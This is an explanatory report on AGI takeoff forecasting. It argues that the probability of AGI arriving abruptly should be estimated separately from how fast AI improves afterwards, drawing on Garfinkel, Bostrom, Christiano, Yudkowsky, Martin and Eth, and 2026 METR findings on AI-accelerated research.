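# The probability that AGI arrives abruptly and catches safety work unprepared, as distinct from how fast AI improves afterwards

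## What abrupt arrival means and how it differs from speed after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at or above human level. Some researchers expect it to arrive abruptly, after systems that were much less capable and had changed the world little. Others expect it to be one more step in a long run of increasingly capable systems. A separate disagreement is about how fast AI will improve once AGI exists. It might continue at a familiar pace, or it might far surpass human ability within months or even days. People often use "fast takeoff" for both the abrupt arrival and the rapid improvement, although one can happen without the other.

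Both affect how much time AI safety researchers have to work out how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. An abrupt arrival removes years they could have spent studying weaker systems with the same faults, and rapid improvement afterwards takes away the time to correct what they got wrong.

### Basic terms

Whether AGI's arrival looks abrupt depends partly on how AGI is defined. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, says AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. Someone who counts a system that can do most office work as AGI would date its arrival earlier, and might see a gradual approach where Byrnes sees none. Expert surveys often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply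 than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes cost.

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises how the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Length is measured from human-level AI, so a takeoff of any length could follow any path to that level, whether abrupt or gradual.

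A "discontinuity" is a jump well above the past trend of some measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. In computer chess, the research group counts a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier progress. The size therefore depends on the earlier trend. A gain of ten points in a year is a large discontinuity if the measure used to gain one point a year, but not if it always gained ten.

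AI Impacts excludes cases where a quantity rises from zero for the first time, such as the number of scooters of a new brand on the first day of production, because this yardstick would count every such rise as infinitely large. The number of AGI systems will go from zero to one however AGI arrives, so judging whether the arrival was abrupt requires broader measures, such as the range of tasks AI can do or the economic value it produces.

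An "intelligence explosion" is accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The British mathematician Irving John Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an explosion would follow. An explosion could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it, but AI Impacts points out that it would not strictly be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

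### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the two jumps separate names in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). He used "sudden emergence" for a jump to AGI from systems of little consequence, and "explosive aftermath" for a jump from AGI to something far more capable. According to the wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, the reason for having both terms is that it is often unclear which jump someone means by "hard takeoff".

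People still confuse abrupt arrival with speed after AGI, despite the new vocabulary. After Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, several reviewers objected that its argument assumed an unexplained break in AI development. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their objections ("foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion). This break lies between AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), whereas AI Impacts looks for discontinuities on the path to AGI.

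Garfinkel's picture of sudden emergence is the "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. He described it in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). For some time, AI progress brings only narrow applications, such as self-driving cars or software that diagnoses disease from images, which together have little effect on the world. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears whose abilities resemble a person's along most dimensions, and which is not much better or worse than a human at any given mental task. Lempel asked whether the phrase also covered the explosion that many people expect next. Garfinkel said he mainly meant the arrival, and treated any further jump as a question to ask once such a system exists.

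There is no precise size at which a jump counts as abrupt, as Garfinkel admitted. He offered economic growth as a rough proxy, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had said the world was very unlikely to move suddenly to a year of 50% growth or more. Even a jump to 25%, from a norm of about 3%, would be unprecedented.

One alternative, which Garfinkel called "smooth expansion", continues a pattern already visible in AI research. Each year, AI systems take on some tasks that only people could do before, and individual systems cover a wider range of tasks and work for longer with more independence. Eventually one system can do everything a person can. By then it may already be far better than people at most tasks, and many other highly capable systems would exist alongside it, so the exact date it became AGI would not matter much.

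Lempel asked Garfinkel whether narrow systems good enough to do much of the world's science would produce AGI almost at once, since programming AI is part of science. Garfinkel replied that science consists of many different tasks. Staff at a chip maker such as Intel or Nvidia, for example, design chips, plan and build factories, and find supplies, among many other things. AI could take over a growing share of these tasks without science switching from human to automated in any single year. He also warned against picturing the result as today's economy with AI in today's jobs, just as a forecaster who pictured industrialisation as tractors replacing ploughs would have missed railways and tanks.

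In the other alternative, very general systems never become important. Garfinkel attributed this view to his colleague Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that people overestimate the role of general systems. Specialised systems often perform better and are easier to build. In 2020, for example, it was easier to make a separate program for each Atari game than one program for all of them. Economies and organisms also tend to become more specialised as they grow. And since the classic fears about AI concern general systems, cautious developers have a reason to build narrow ones. The Atari example is dated because a single large language model now does many jobs that would have needed separate systems in 2020. The economic argument still holds because one general model can supply many specialised products. Garfinkel himself thought the most likely outcome was a gradual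 mixture of systems with different degrees of generality and independence, which would be messier than either alternative.

### Where the older literature put its effort

Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins with the same passage and studies growth from "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses its abilities to improve itself. The philosopher David Thorstad says the "singularity hypothesis", which is much the same idea, begins by supposing that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence. None of these starting points requires the machine to have arrived abruptly.

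The division of labour is most explicit in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote in the preface that most of the book is about "what happens after". The chapter on takeoff separates the difficulty of reaching human-level ability from the difficulty of going beyond it. Bostrom thought the first mattered mainly for predicting when a takeoff would begin, and concentrated on what came next.

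The chapter also considers abrupt arrival. Bostrom suggested that AI research might seem hopelessly lost until an unexpected breakthrough showed that the goal was a few steps away. If programmers lacked one key insight until everything else was ready, finding it might take the AI from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. AGI's arrival and the rapid improvement after it would then be a single event. Bostrom raised these as possibilities, which does not show that they are likely.

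In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel complained that classic presentations of AI risk often assumed something like the brain in a box, while they discussed the later jump at length. Yudkowsky did argue directly for an abrupt arrival elsewhere, notably in a debate with Christiano. More recent work on the aftermath need not assume an abrupt arrival. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, which could be true whether such AI arrived suddenly or gradually.

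### What "sudden" can mean

Even when "sudden" clearly refers to the arrival of AGI, it has more than one meaning. It can mean a break in the trend, which AI Impacts measures, or a steep trend with no break. It can also mean that the whole transition takes little calendar time.

A break from trend and fast progress can each occur without the other. If a measure of AI ability rises by one point a decade for fifty years and then gains twenty points in four years, the break equals two centuries of progress at the earlier rate, but safety researchers still have four years to react. A measure that has doubled every month since records began would show no break, yet it would rise 64-fold in half a year. For anyone who has to run experiments or pass laws, calendar time is the most pressing of the three. A break does harm in a different way, by making forecasts that extend the old trend wrong.

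Whether economic growth shows a break can depend on how one draws the curve. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. One can read these figures as three separate modes of growth with breaks between them, or as points on one accelerating curve.

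Abruptness can also depend on what one measures. Bostrom imagines an AI with two parts, one holding specialised techniques and the other a general ability to reason. While the general part is weaker, its solutions are always inferior, so it adds nothing to the system's performance even if it is improving quickly. Once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system starts to improve at the general part's pace, although nobody is putting in more effort.

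Surprise is a separate matter, because it depends on what observers knew. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate of growth, society is transformed. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky similarly argues that people think of the "village idiot" and Einstein as the two ends of the intelligence scale, so an AI climbing steadily past mice and chimpanzees seems merely stupid until it crosses the narrow human range in perhaps a month.

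Conversely, a break in the trend need not surprise the people who caused it. A secret project, for example, could surprise everyone except its own staff. Garfinkel, speaking to Lempel and colleagues, compared the brain in a box scenario to the proof of a mathematical theorem, which is hard to see coming. He compared smooth expansion to progress in computer hardware, where nobody expects to wake up and find that computers are 10,000 times faster.

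### Four combinations

Byrnes argues that AGI will arrive abruptly and improve fast afterwards. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain. He guesses that taking it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would require only 0 to 30 person-years of research, even if it never improved itself. He thinks that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance instead see large language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

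Hanson and Christiano both expect a gradual arrival, but they differ greatly about speed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson compared the AI revolution to the agricultural and industrial ones, which had no single moment of change. Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within four years before it first doubled within one year. The essay calls this a "slow takeoff", which is a misleading name for the aftermath, when the economy would grow by 100% in a year.

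It is easy to overlook the possibility that AGI arrives abruptly but then improves slowly. One way this could happen is if the first AGI needs a supercomputer, because adding hardware would be expensive. Bostrom remarks that an AI that first runs on a personal computer could be scaled up a thousandfold for about a million dollars, whereas one that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. The table counts improvement as fast if AI far surpasses human ability within a few years of AGI, and as slow if that takes decades.

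| | Fast improvement after AGI | Slow improvement after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt arrival** | A small team finds a brain-like learning algorithm that runs on one gaming graphics card. A little more work turns it into superintelligence, in a world that had seen nothing like it (Byrnes). | A missing insight yields one human-level system within a month, but it fills a supercomputer. More copies have to wait for new chip factories, and better designs prove hard to find, so superintelligence takes decades (hypothetical). |
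| **Gradual arrival** | AI takes over more of the economy each year, and world output doubles in four years. More capable AI then speeds up research further, and output doubles in one year (Christiano). | Many inventors improve many AI technologies over decades, each building on the last, as the steam engine led to the railway. AI passes human level in one field after another and keeps to a similar pace afterwards (after Hanson). |

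## Why the two probabilities can be separated, and where they are linked

All four combinations in the table are possible, so neither an abrupt arrival nor fast improvement afterwards logically implies the other. That alone is a weak reason to estimate their probabilities separately, because separate estimates are useful only if different facts bear on them.

### Different facts for each question

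Whether AGI arrives abruptly depends on the path of research before it. The last step could be very large if researchers lack a single idea that would make everything else work, but each step will probably be small if they instead need a hundred small improvements. How fast AI improves afterwards depends on how much progress a given amount of research by AI produces. Each improvement might be only slightly harder to find than the one before, or the easy ones might run out almost at once.

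*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) gives whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, as a likely example of an abrupt arrival. An emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. Yet the finished emulation could be slow to improve. If its makers copied a brain without understanding it, the emulation would know no more than they did about how to design a better one. Conversely, a series of small steps could lead to a system that finds improvements easily.

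Garfinkel, speaking to Lempel and colleagues, also distinguished the pace of change from how quickly that pace rises. Technology changes far faster today than it did centuries ago, but the acceleration took hundreds of years. He put the chance of a large jump like the brain in a box below 10%, and the chance that change eventually becomes radically faster at one in three or more. If it does, he thought it less than 5% likely that the transition would take two years or less. He stressed that all these numbers were rough, but they show that someone can doubt an abrupt arrival and still take the possibility of much faster change seriously.

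### What a single figure leaves out

An example with invented numbers shows how much information a single probability for "fast takeoff" leaves out. Suppose the probability of an abrupt arrival is 0.15, and the probability of fast improvement afterwards is 0.5 if the arrival is abrupt and 0.3 if it is gradual. Multiplying gives the probability of each combination of arrival and improvement.

| | Fast improvement | Slow improvement | Total |
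|---|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt arrival** | 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% | 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% | 15% |
| **Gradual arrival** | 0.85 × 0.3 = 25.5% | 0.85 × 0.7 = 59.5% | 85% |
| **Total** | 33% | 67% | 100% |

In the example, fast improvement has a probability of 33%, and 77% of that (25.5 of the 33 percentage points) follows a gradual arrival. Abrupt arrivals are more likely to lead to fast improvement, but gradual arrivals are much more common.

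Someone with these beliefs could give four answers to the question "How likely is a fast takeoff?": 15% if the phrase means an abrupt arrival, 33% if it means fast improvement afterwards, 7.5% if it means both, and 40.5% if either is enough. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore seem to disagree by a factor of five.

Forecasters can also agree on the probability of fast improvement but disagree about how AGI will arrive. One might give an abrupt arrival a 33% chance and think that fast improvement would always follow an abrupt arrival and never a gradual one. Another might rule out an abrupt arrival and still give fast improvement a 33% chance. Both put the chance of fast improvement at 33%, but the first expects any fast improvement to come without much warning, while the second expects years of increasingly capable systems before it.

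The chance of getting both an abrupt arrival and fast improvement depends on how the two are linked. If an abrupt arrival has a 15% chance and fast improvement has a 33% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 15%. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to estimate how likely fast improvement is after each kind of arrival.

### Martin and Eth's four questions

Martin and Eth tried to map those links. Their work belongs to a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk, which represents disputed claims about AI as nodes in a diagram and draws arrows where one claim affects the probability of another. They split takeoff into four questions:

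- Will there be an intelligence explosion?
- Will there be a "discontinuity around HLMI without self-improvement"?
- How fast will the world economy grow once HLMI is a mature technology?
- Will many comparably powerful systems exist, or only a few?

They use HLMI to mean machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or can quickly learn to do it. The words "without self-improvement" exclude jumps that AI causes by improving itself, which keeps the discontinuity separate from the intelligence explosion.

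The probability of a jump up to HLMI depends first on whether hardware or software is the last requirement to be met. If it is hardware, there will be a jump only if a system with slightly too little computing power is much less capable than one with enough. If it is software, there will be a jump if the final piece makes all the others work, or if few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one provides much of the remaining improvement. Martin and Eth provisionally define "few" as at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning, plus at most nine smaller advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect more breakthroughs to be needed if intelligence is hard to improve near the human level.

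The intelligence explosion has different inputs. Martin and Eth expect one through software if HLMI exists, further improvements do not become harder at a rapidly growing rate, there is no ceiling just above human ability, and progress depends mainly on researchers' intelligence rather than on physical processes that cannot be sped up. An explosion could also come through hardware, if AI designs better hardware that runs more AI researchers, which then improve the hardware further. The kind of HLMI that comes first affects the discontinuity but has no direct effect on the explosion, because Martin and Eth assume that if the first kind cannot improve explosively and another can, someone will eventually build the other.

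Economic growth depends partly on whether there is an intelligence explosion, which would keep shortening the time the economy takes to double. Without one, Martin and Eth expect a new steady rate of growth, which they estimate from the agricultural and industrial revolutions and then adjust for how easy AI is to improve. The historical comparison alone suggests that the economy would double in perhaps days to weeks, so even someone who rejects an intelligence explosion might expect extremely fast change. The number of powerful systems depends partly on whether there is a discontinuity, because the first project to make a sudden jump would probably be alone for a while.

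Disputes about "fast takeoff" can be about how AGI arrives or about how fast AI improves afterwards. In Martin and Eth's classification, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity, so their dispute is largely about arrival. Christiano and Hanson both reject a discontinuity and disagree about what follows. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion and Hanson does not, although Hanson still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months.

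Martin and Eth's discontinuity can be a jump up to HLMI, a jump from HLMI to something much more capable, or both, so its probability is not the probability that AGI arrives abruptly. In their model, whether a discontinuity happens and how fast the economy grows afterwards are distinct questions, but they are positively linked because both depend on how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level. If improvement there is easy, fewer breakthroughs probably remain, which makes a discontinuity more likely, and the economy probably grows faster afterwards.

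### When AI speeds up research before AGI

Lempel asked Garfinkel about narrow systems that can program AI. With such systems, AI would do some of the research before AGI, which this report has so far treated as the work of people. If they quickly produced AGI, the feedback that people associate with the period after AGI would also cause its arrival. Martin and Eth's four questions don't clearly cover this possibility, since their discontinuity excludes self-improvement and their explosion starts once HLMI exists.

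Garfinkel replied that AI would take over the many tasks of science one by one, with no sudden switch in any single year, using chip making as his example. But Lempel had asked about the work of programming AI, which needs no factories and involves a narrower range of tasks, so it could be automated well before the rest of science. Garfinkel also assumed that the range of tasks AI can do would grow steadily, though he acknowledged that someone could instead expect a sudden increase.

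Even if automation proceeds steadily, research can speed up sharply near the end. Suppose research consists of equally long tasks done one after another, and AI does its share instantly. Research then goes twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. If AI took over another tenth of the tasks each year, research would be five times as fast after eight years and ten times as fast after nine, and in the tenth year human work would stop limiting it. Garfinkel would be right that the switch didn't happen in any single year, but most of the acceleration would come at the end. Real research would speed up less sharply, because AI also takes time to work and experiments need computing power.

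Lempel tried another version of the objection, in which the jump comes when one AI system can contribute more to AI progress than all the others combined. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might extend its lead, but said that some interesting jump must already have happened for it to get so far ahead. His reply is a good answer to the idea that a single dominant system explains an abrupt arrival, but it does not cover a case where many similar systems speed up research together, at one company or at several.

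In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studying how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that a large acceleration could make extreme and dangerous capabilities emerge suddenly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More computing power did not explain the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors), reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, although human researchers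 still direct the work.

Part of the evidence fits Garfinkel's reply. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the overall speed-up. Such a gap would be expected if AI helped greatly with some tasks and little with others. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because the productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews about a model that had existed for only a short time. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

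The finding affects whether the two probabilities can be separated, because the feedback has started while people still do part of the research. If the feedback strengthens before AGI arrives, the returns to automated research will affect AGI's arrival as well as what follows, and evidence about those returns will bear on both probabilities. It is harder to say how far the finding can be relied on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

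### Causes common to both

Both jumps could also have the same cause, such as the single missing insight that Bostrom described. In *Foom & Doom 1*, for example, Byrnes expects one new kind of AI to lead to both the sudden arrival and the rapid improvement. An overhang, a stock of unused computing power or data, could have a similar effect if a new system could suddenly use it. Martin and Eth do not think an overhang is enough on its own to cause a jump, because AI might use it up gradually on the way to HLMI. But if something else causes a jump, an overhang makes it much bigger.

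A common cause can account for the whole link in the worked example. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that one missing insight stands between current AI and AGI. If so, the probability of an abrupt arrival is 30% and that of fast improvement is 84%. If not, the probabilities are 10% and 16%. Suppose also that nothing else connects the two. The totals then match the table above: 15% for an abrupt arrival, 33% for fast improvement and 7.5% for both. In this example, an abrupt arrival makes fast improvement more likely only because it is evidence for the missing insight, not because it speeds up later progress.

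A forecaster who became certain that there is a missing insight would have to raise both probabilities, from 15% to 30% for an abrupt arrival and from 33% to 84% for fast improvement afterwards. But news that chip factories take longer to build than expected would mainly affect the probability of fast improvement and barely change that of an abrupt arrival.

Fast improvement might be more likely after a gradual arrival of AGI than after an abrupt one. A gradual arrival could leave developers with mature research systems, large data centres and plenty of experience in using AI to improve AI, none of which would be available to an AGI that appeared suddenly in an unprepared laboratory. On the other hand, if AI gradually uses up an overhang before AGI, there is less left to exploit afterwards. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the progress after AGI needs equipment and experience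 that only a gradual arrival would provide.

### When there is no single moment of AGI

Both probabilities assume that AGI arrives at an identifiable time, but AI does not acquire all its abilities at once. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, the date of AGI's arrival depends on which tasks the definition requires.

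The leading systems of late 2026 are in this position. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed it had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works with a high degree of independence and does better than people at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (Business Standard, 2026) reports mixed results. Astra scored 100% on a test of building software exploits, but only 41.4% on a test of automating a multi-step workflow. On ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, essentially all of which people can solve. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% when it could not.

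AI models are particularly weak at judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a capability update from METR, covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they continue to improve rapidly at tasks with checkable answers.

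The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes how the model rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website, which he thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless, and the model did not detect this. The model also wrote an original research paper with a clever design, but the paper grew to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, which he defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer.

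Whether a given year of progress comes before or after AGI therefore depends on who is judging. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI to the first systems with a broad command of language, and said in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that it had arrived. The table applies several such thresholds for AGI to the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic between October 2025 and October 2026.

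| Threshold for AGI | Position in late 2026 | How the faster progress counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Passed by 2023 | Speed after AGI |
| GPT-6 Astra (Brockman's personal view) | Passed around September 2026 | Almost entirely part of the approach |
| As good as most experts at most computer tasks (Mollick) | Almost reached | Part of the approach |
| Founding a company and building it into a very large business without human help (Byrnes) | Not reached | Part of the approach |

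Moving the threshold for AGI can put the same history in opposite corners of the table of four combinations, even though the technology and its dangers are unchanged. Suppose AI improves slowly for years, advances enormously in one year, and then slows down again. If the threshold lies just below the start of that surge, AGI arrives gradually and then improves fast. If it lies near the top, AGI arrives abruptly and then improves slowly.

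A single scale of "intelligence" can completely hide a surge in what AI can do. Martin and Eth imagine a language model whose accuracy on a text-prediction test rises from 99% to 99.9% as developers add computing power, exactly as the trend predicted. At 99%, the model can plan a day ahead and do little more than write news articles. At 99.9%, it can plan a year ahead and run companies and governments. Its economic usefulness jumps enormously even though its test scores don't. Martin and Eth admit that their own model of AI progress mostly ignores this difference and treats intelligence, capability and usefulness as if they rose together.

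The probabilities of abrupt arrival and of fast improvement therefore each need a stated threshold and measure, and the multiplication in the worked example is valid only if both use the same ones. If we took the chance of abrupt arrival from someone who uses Byrnes's threshold and the chance of fast improvement from someone who thinks AGI came in 2023, the product would match neither person's beliefs. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by asking about more specific events, such as when AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company, and how long after that it will be able to do all the research.

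## Theoretical arguments for and against an abrupt arrival

Two pieces published on 24 February 2018 set out most of the theoretical arguments about an abrupt arrival. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AGI will probably arrive gradually. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced AI Impacts' list of reasons to expect a jump near AGI and counterarguments to them. Large jumps are rare in technology generally, so AI Impacts asks whether each reason makes AGI more prone to them than other inventions. It found none convincing but considers the question open. Grace suspected the list was missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden takeoff a substantial chance.

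### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano's argument against an abrupt arrival has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build it, someone will build the worse version first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an extremely capable one would still transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both are true, AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time AGI appears.

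Competition makes the first premise plausible. Christiano argued that if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits for those six months.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky disputed the second premise. He agreed that AGI will have precursors, since people can always find some in hindsight, but he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. His examples were the first nuclear reactor, which had little effect an hour before it became critical even though it was almost critical by then, and Bitcoin, since nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Bitcoin is a weak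 example because a currency can fail for lack of users however good its technology is, whereas physics sets a threshold below which a reactor is almost useless.

Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and defended it by showing that each argument for a jump might fail. Someone who assumed a sudden arrival could dismiss the arguments for a gradual one in the same way. AI Impacts partly avoids this problem by basing its default on the history of technology, but that history is a good guide only if AGI resembles earlier inventions, and each proposed mechanism for a jump is a reason to think it does not.

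### From other hominids to humans

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made no dramatic difference, but the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. If a modest change to a brain had such large effects, a modest change to an AI system might too. Humans evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in about seven million years. On the essay's scale, which counts evolution from 500 million years ago and AI research from 1955, that corresponds to about one year of AI research, though the essay acknowledges that the comparison is forced.

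AI Impacts objects that natural selection favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, rather than those that were good at science or engineering. By that standard, humans may not have been far ahead of earlier hominids. Apes may therefore have been a small change away from much greater technical ability for a long time, without selection pushing them towards it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it creates one, but companies that care about profit rarely make this mistake. AI developers want their systems to be useful from the start, so Christiano expects them to find such gains early.

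Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets groups accumulate knowledge, rather than to superior individual intelligence. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at something evolution plausibly selected for, and that this explains human success better than sharing ideas does.

In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that the reason for the evolutionary change matters less than how small it was. A few genetic changes turned an animal suited to chimpanzee life into one that could learn to build a nuclear plant, although its ancestors had only needed to chip handaxes and outwit each other. He concluded that some designs must gain ability in many fields at once from a small addition. Human evolution is good evidence that such designs exist, but it does not show that AI developers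 will arrive at one from a system as limited as a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky himself said that generality should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it. He considered GPT-3, a language model from 2020, broader but shallower than an animal at a similar stage.

### A missing component or a simple core

People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, and if it is also very valuable, each step brings a large gain. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution produced it fairly quickly, and the mental moves that people use in the board game go might be enough for much of their other thinking. Deep learning might even be the right algorithm already, in which case developers mainly need more hardware. Adding hardware would normally bring gradual progress, so this argument supports an abrupt arrival only if AGI also needs a component that nobody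 has found yet.

People have discovered many simple and valuable things without causing large jumps. To expect a jump from AGI, AI Impacts would therefore need strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the finished system's ability, so the last insight could cause a jump. He also thought a jump could come from combining known methods. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shocked specialists in 2020, though the methods it combined probably already existed in the field. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that AI applications up to then had depended relatively little on key insights, and he saw no reason for AGI to depend on them more. Yudkowsky offered the transformer as a counterexample.

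A simple idea can take a long time to become powerful. The transformer was a key insight, but it did not lead to an abrupt arrival. Developers spent years on larger training runs and many smaller improvements before language models became useful for much professional work. In a reply to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader says that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, even though developing them took many years of research.

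Evolution offers some evidence against a single decisive component in the brain. It works through small changes, most of which have to be useful when they appear, so a brain with only some of the human innovations should still be useful. But engineers who copy the brain could add its parts in a different order. If they leave until last a part that all the others need, they could get almost no results until they add it.

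### Unused hardware and data

Developers need more computing power to search for a good AI design than to train one system, and more to train a system than to run it. Whoever finds a design for AGI might therefore have enough hardware to run a huge number of copies at once. AI Impacts replies that most software can also be copied widely as soon as it exists. Someone who writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines immediately, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copies of AGI would cause a jump in the world's total intelligence only if the first one was already far better than the programs it replaced. The hardware would then make an existing jump bigger, as Martin and Eth also concluded.

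Another version of the argument is that if bigger brains are disproportionately more capable, bigger AI systems might be too. But then developers would have bought more hardware long before AGI, leaving little further gain from size to exploit.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much room would be left to increase spending. Yudkowsky expected a promising result to persuade a company's board to spend far more. In his example, researchers build a working artificial mind, make it 100 times larger with 100 times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. Christiano answered that something is much easier to improve when people have spent little on it. He guessed that progress in Go would look smooth after accounting for the change from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. In 2021 he put annual spending on AI research at around $10 billion, and thought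 it might reach trillions before the most dramatic changes. If it did, no company could suddenly multiply its spending by 100.

The same issue applies to data. Yudkowsky pointed out that an early AGI might be able to use existing machine-learning methods, which can master any field with a large enough dataset. Our ancestors had no such help when they became capable of general thought. But today's language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a new system would gain an advantage only if it could learn much more from the same text. The overhang arguments therefore hold only if existing methods lack a component needed to exploit the available resources fully.

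### Thresholds of generality and usefulness

Steady technical progress can have sudden practical effects. For example, a boat that improves a little each year will one day be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with the example of an imaginary gun that is 100 times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than if they travel just under. Manufacturers would know this, so they would be willing to spend almost 100 times as much to make the faster gun. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the gun's cost would rise almost as much as its usefulness.

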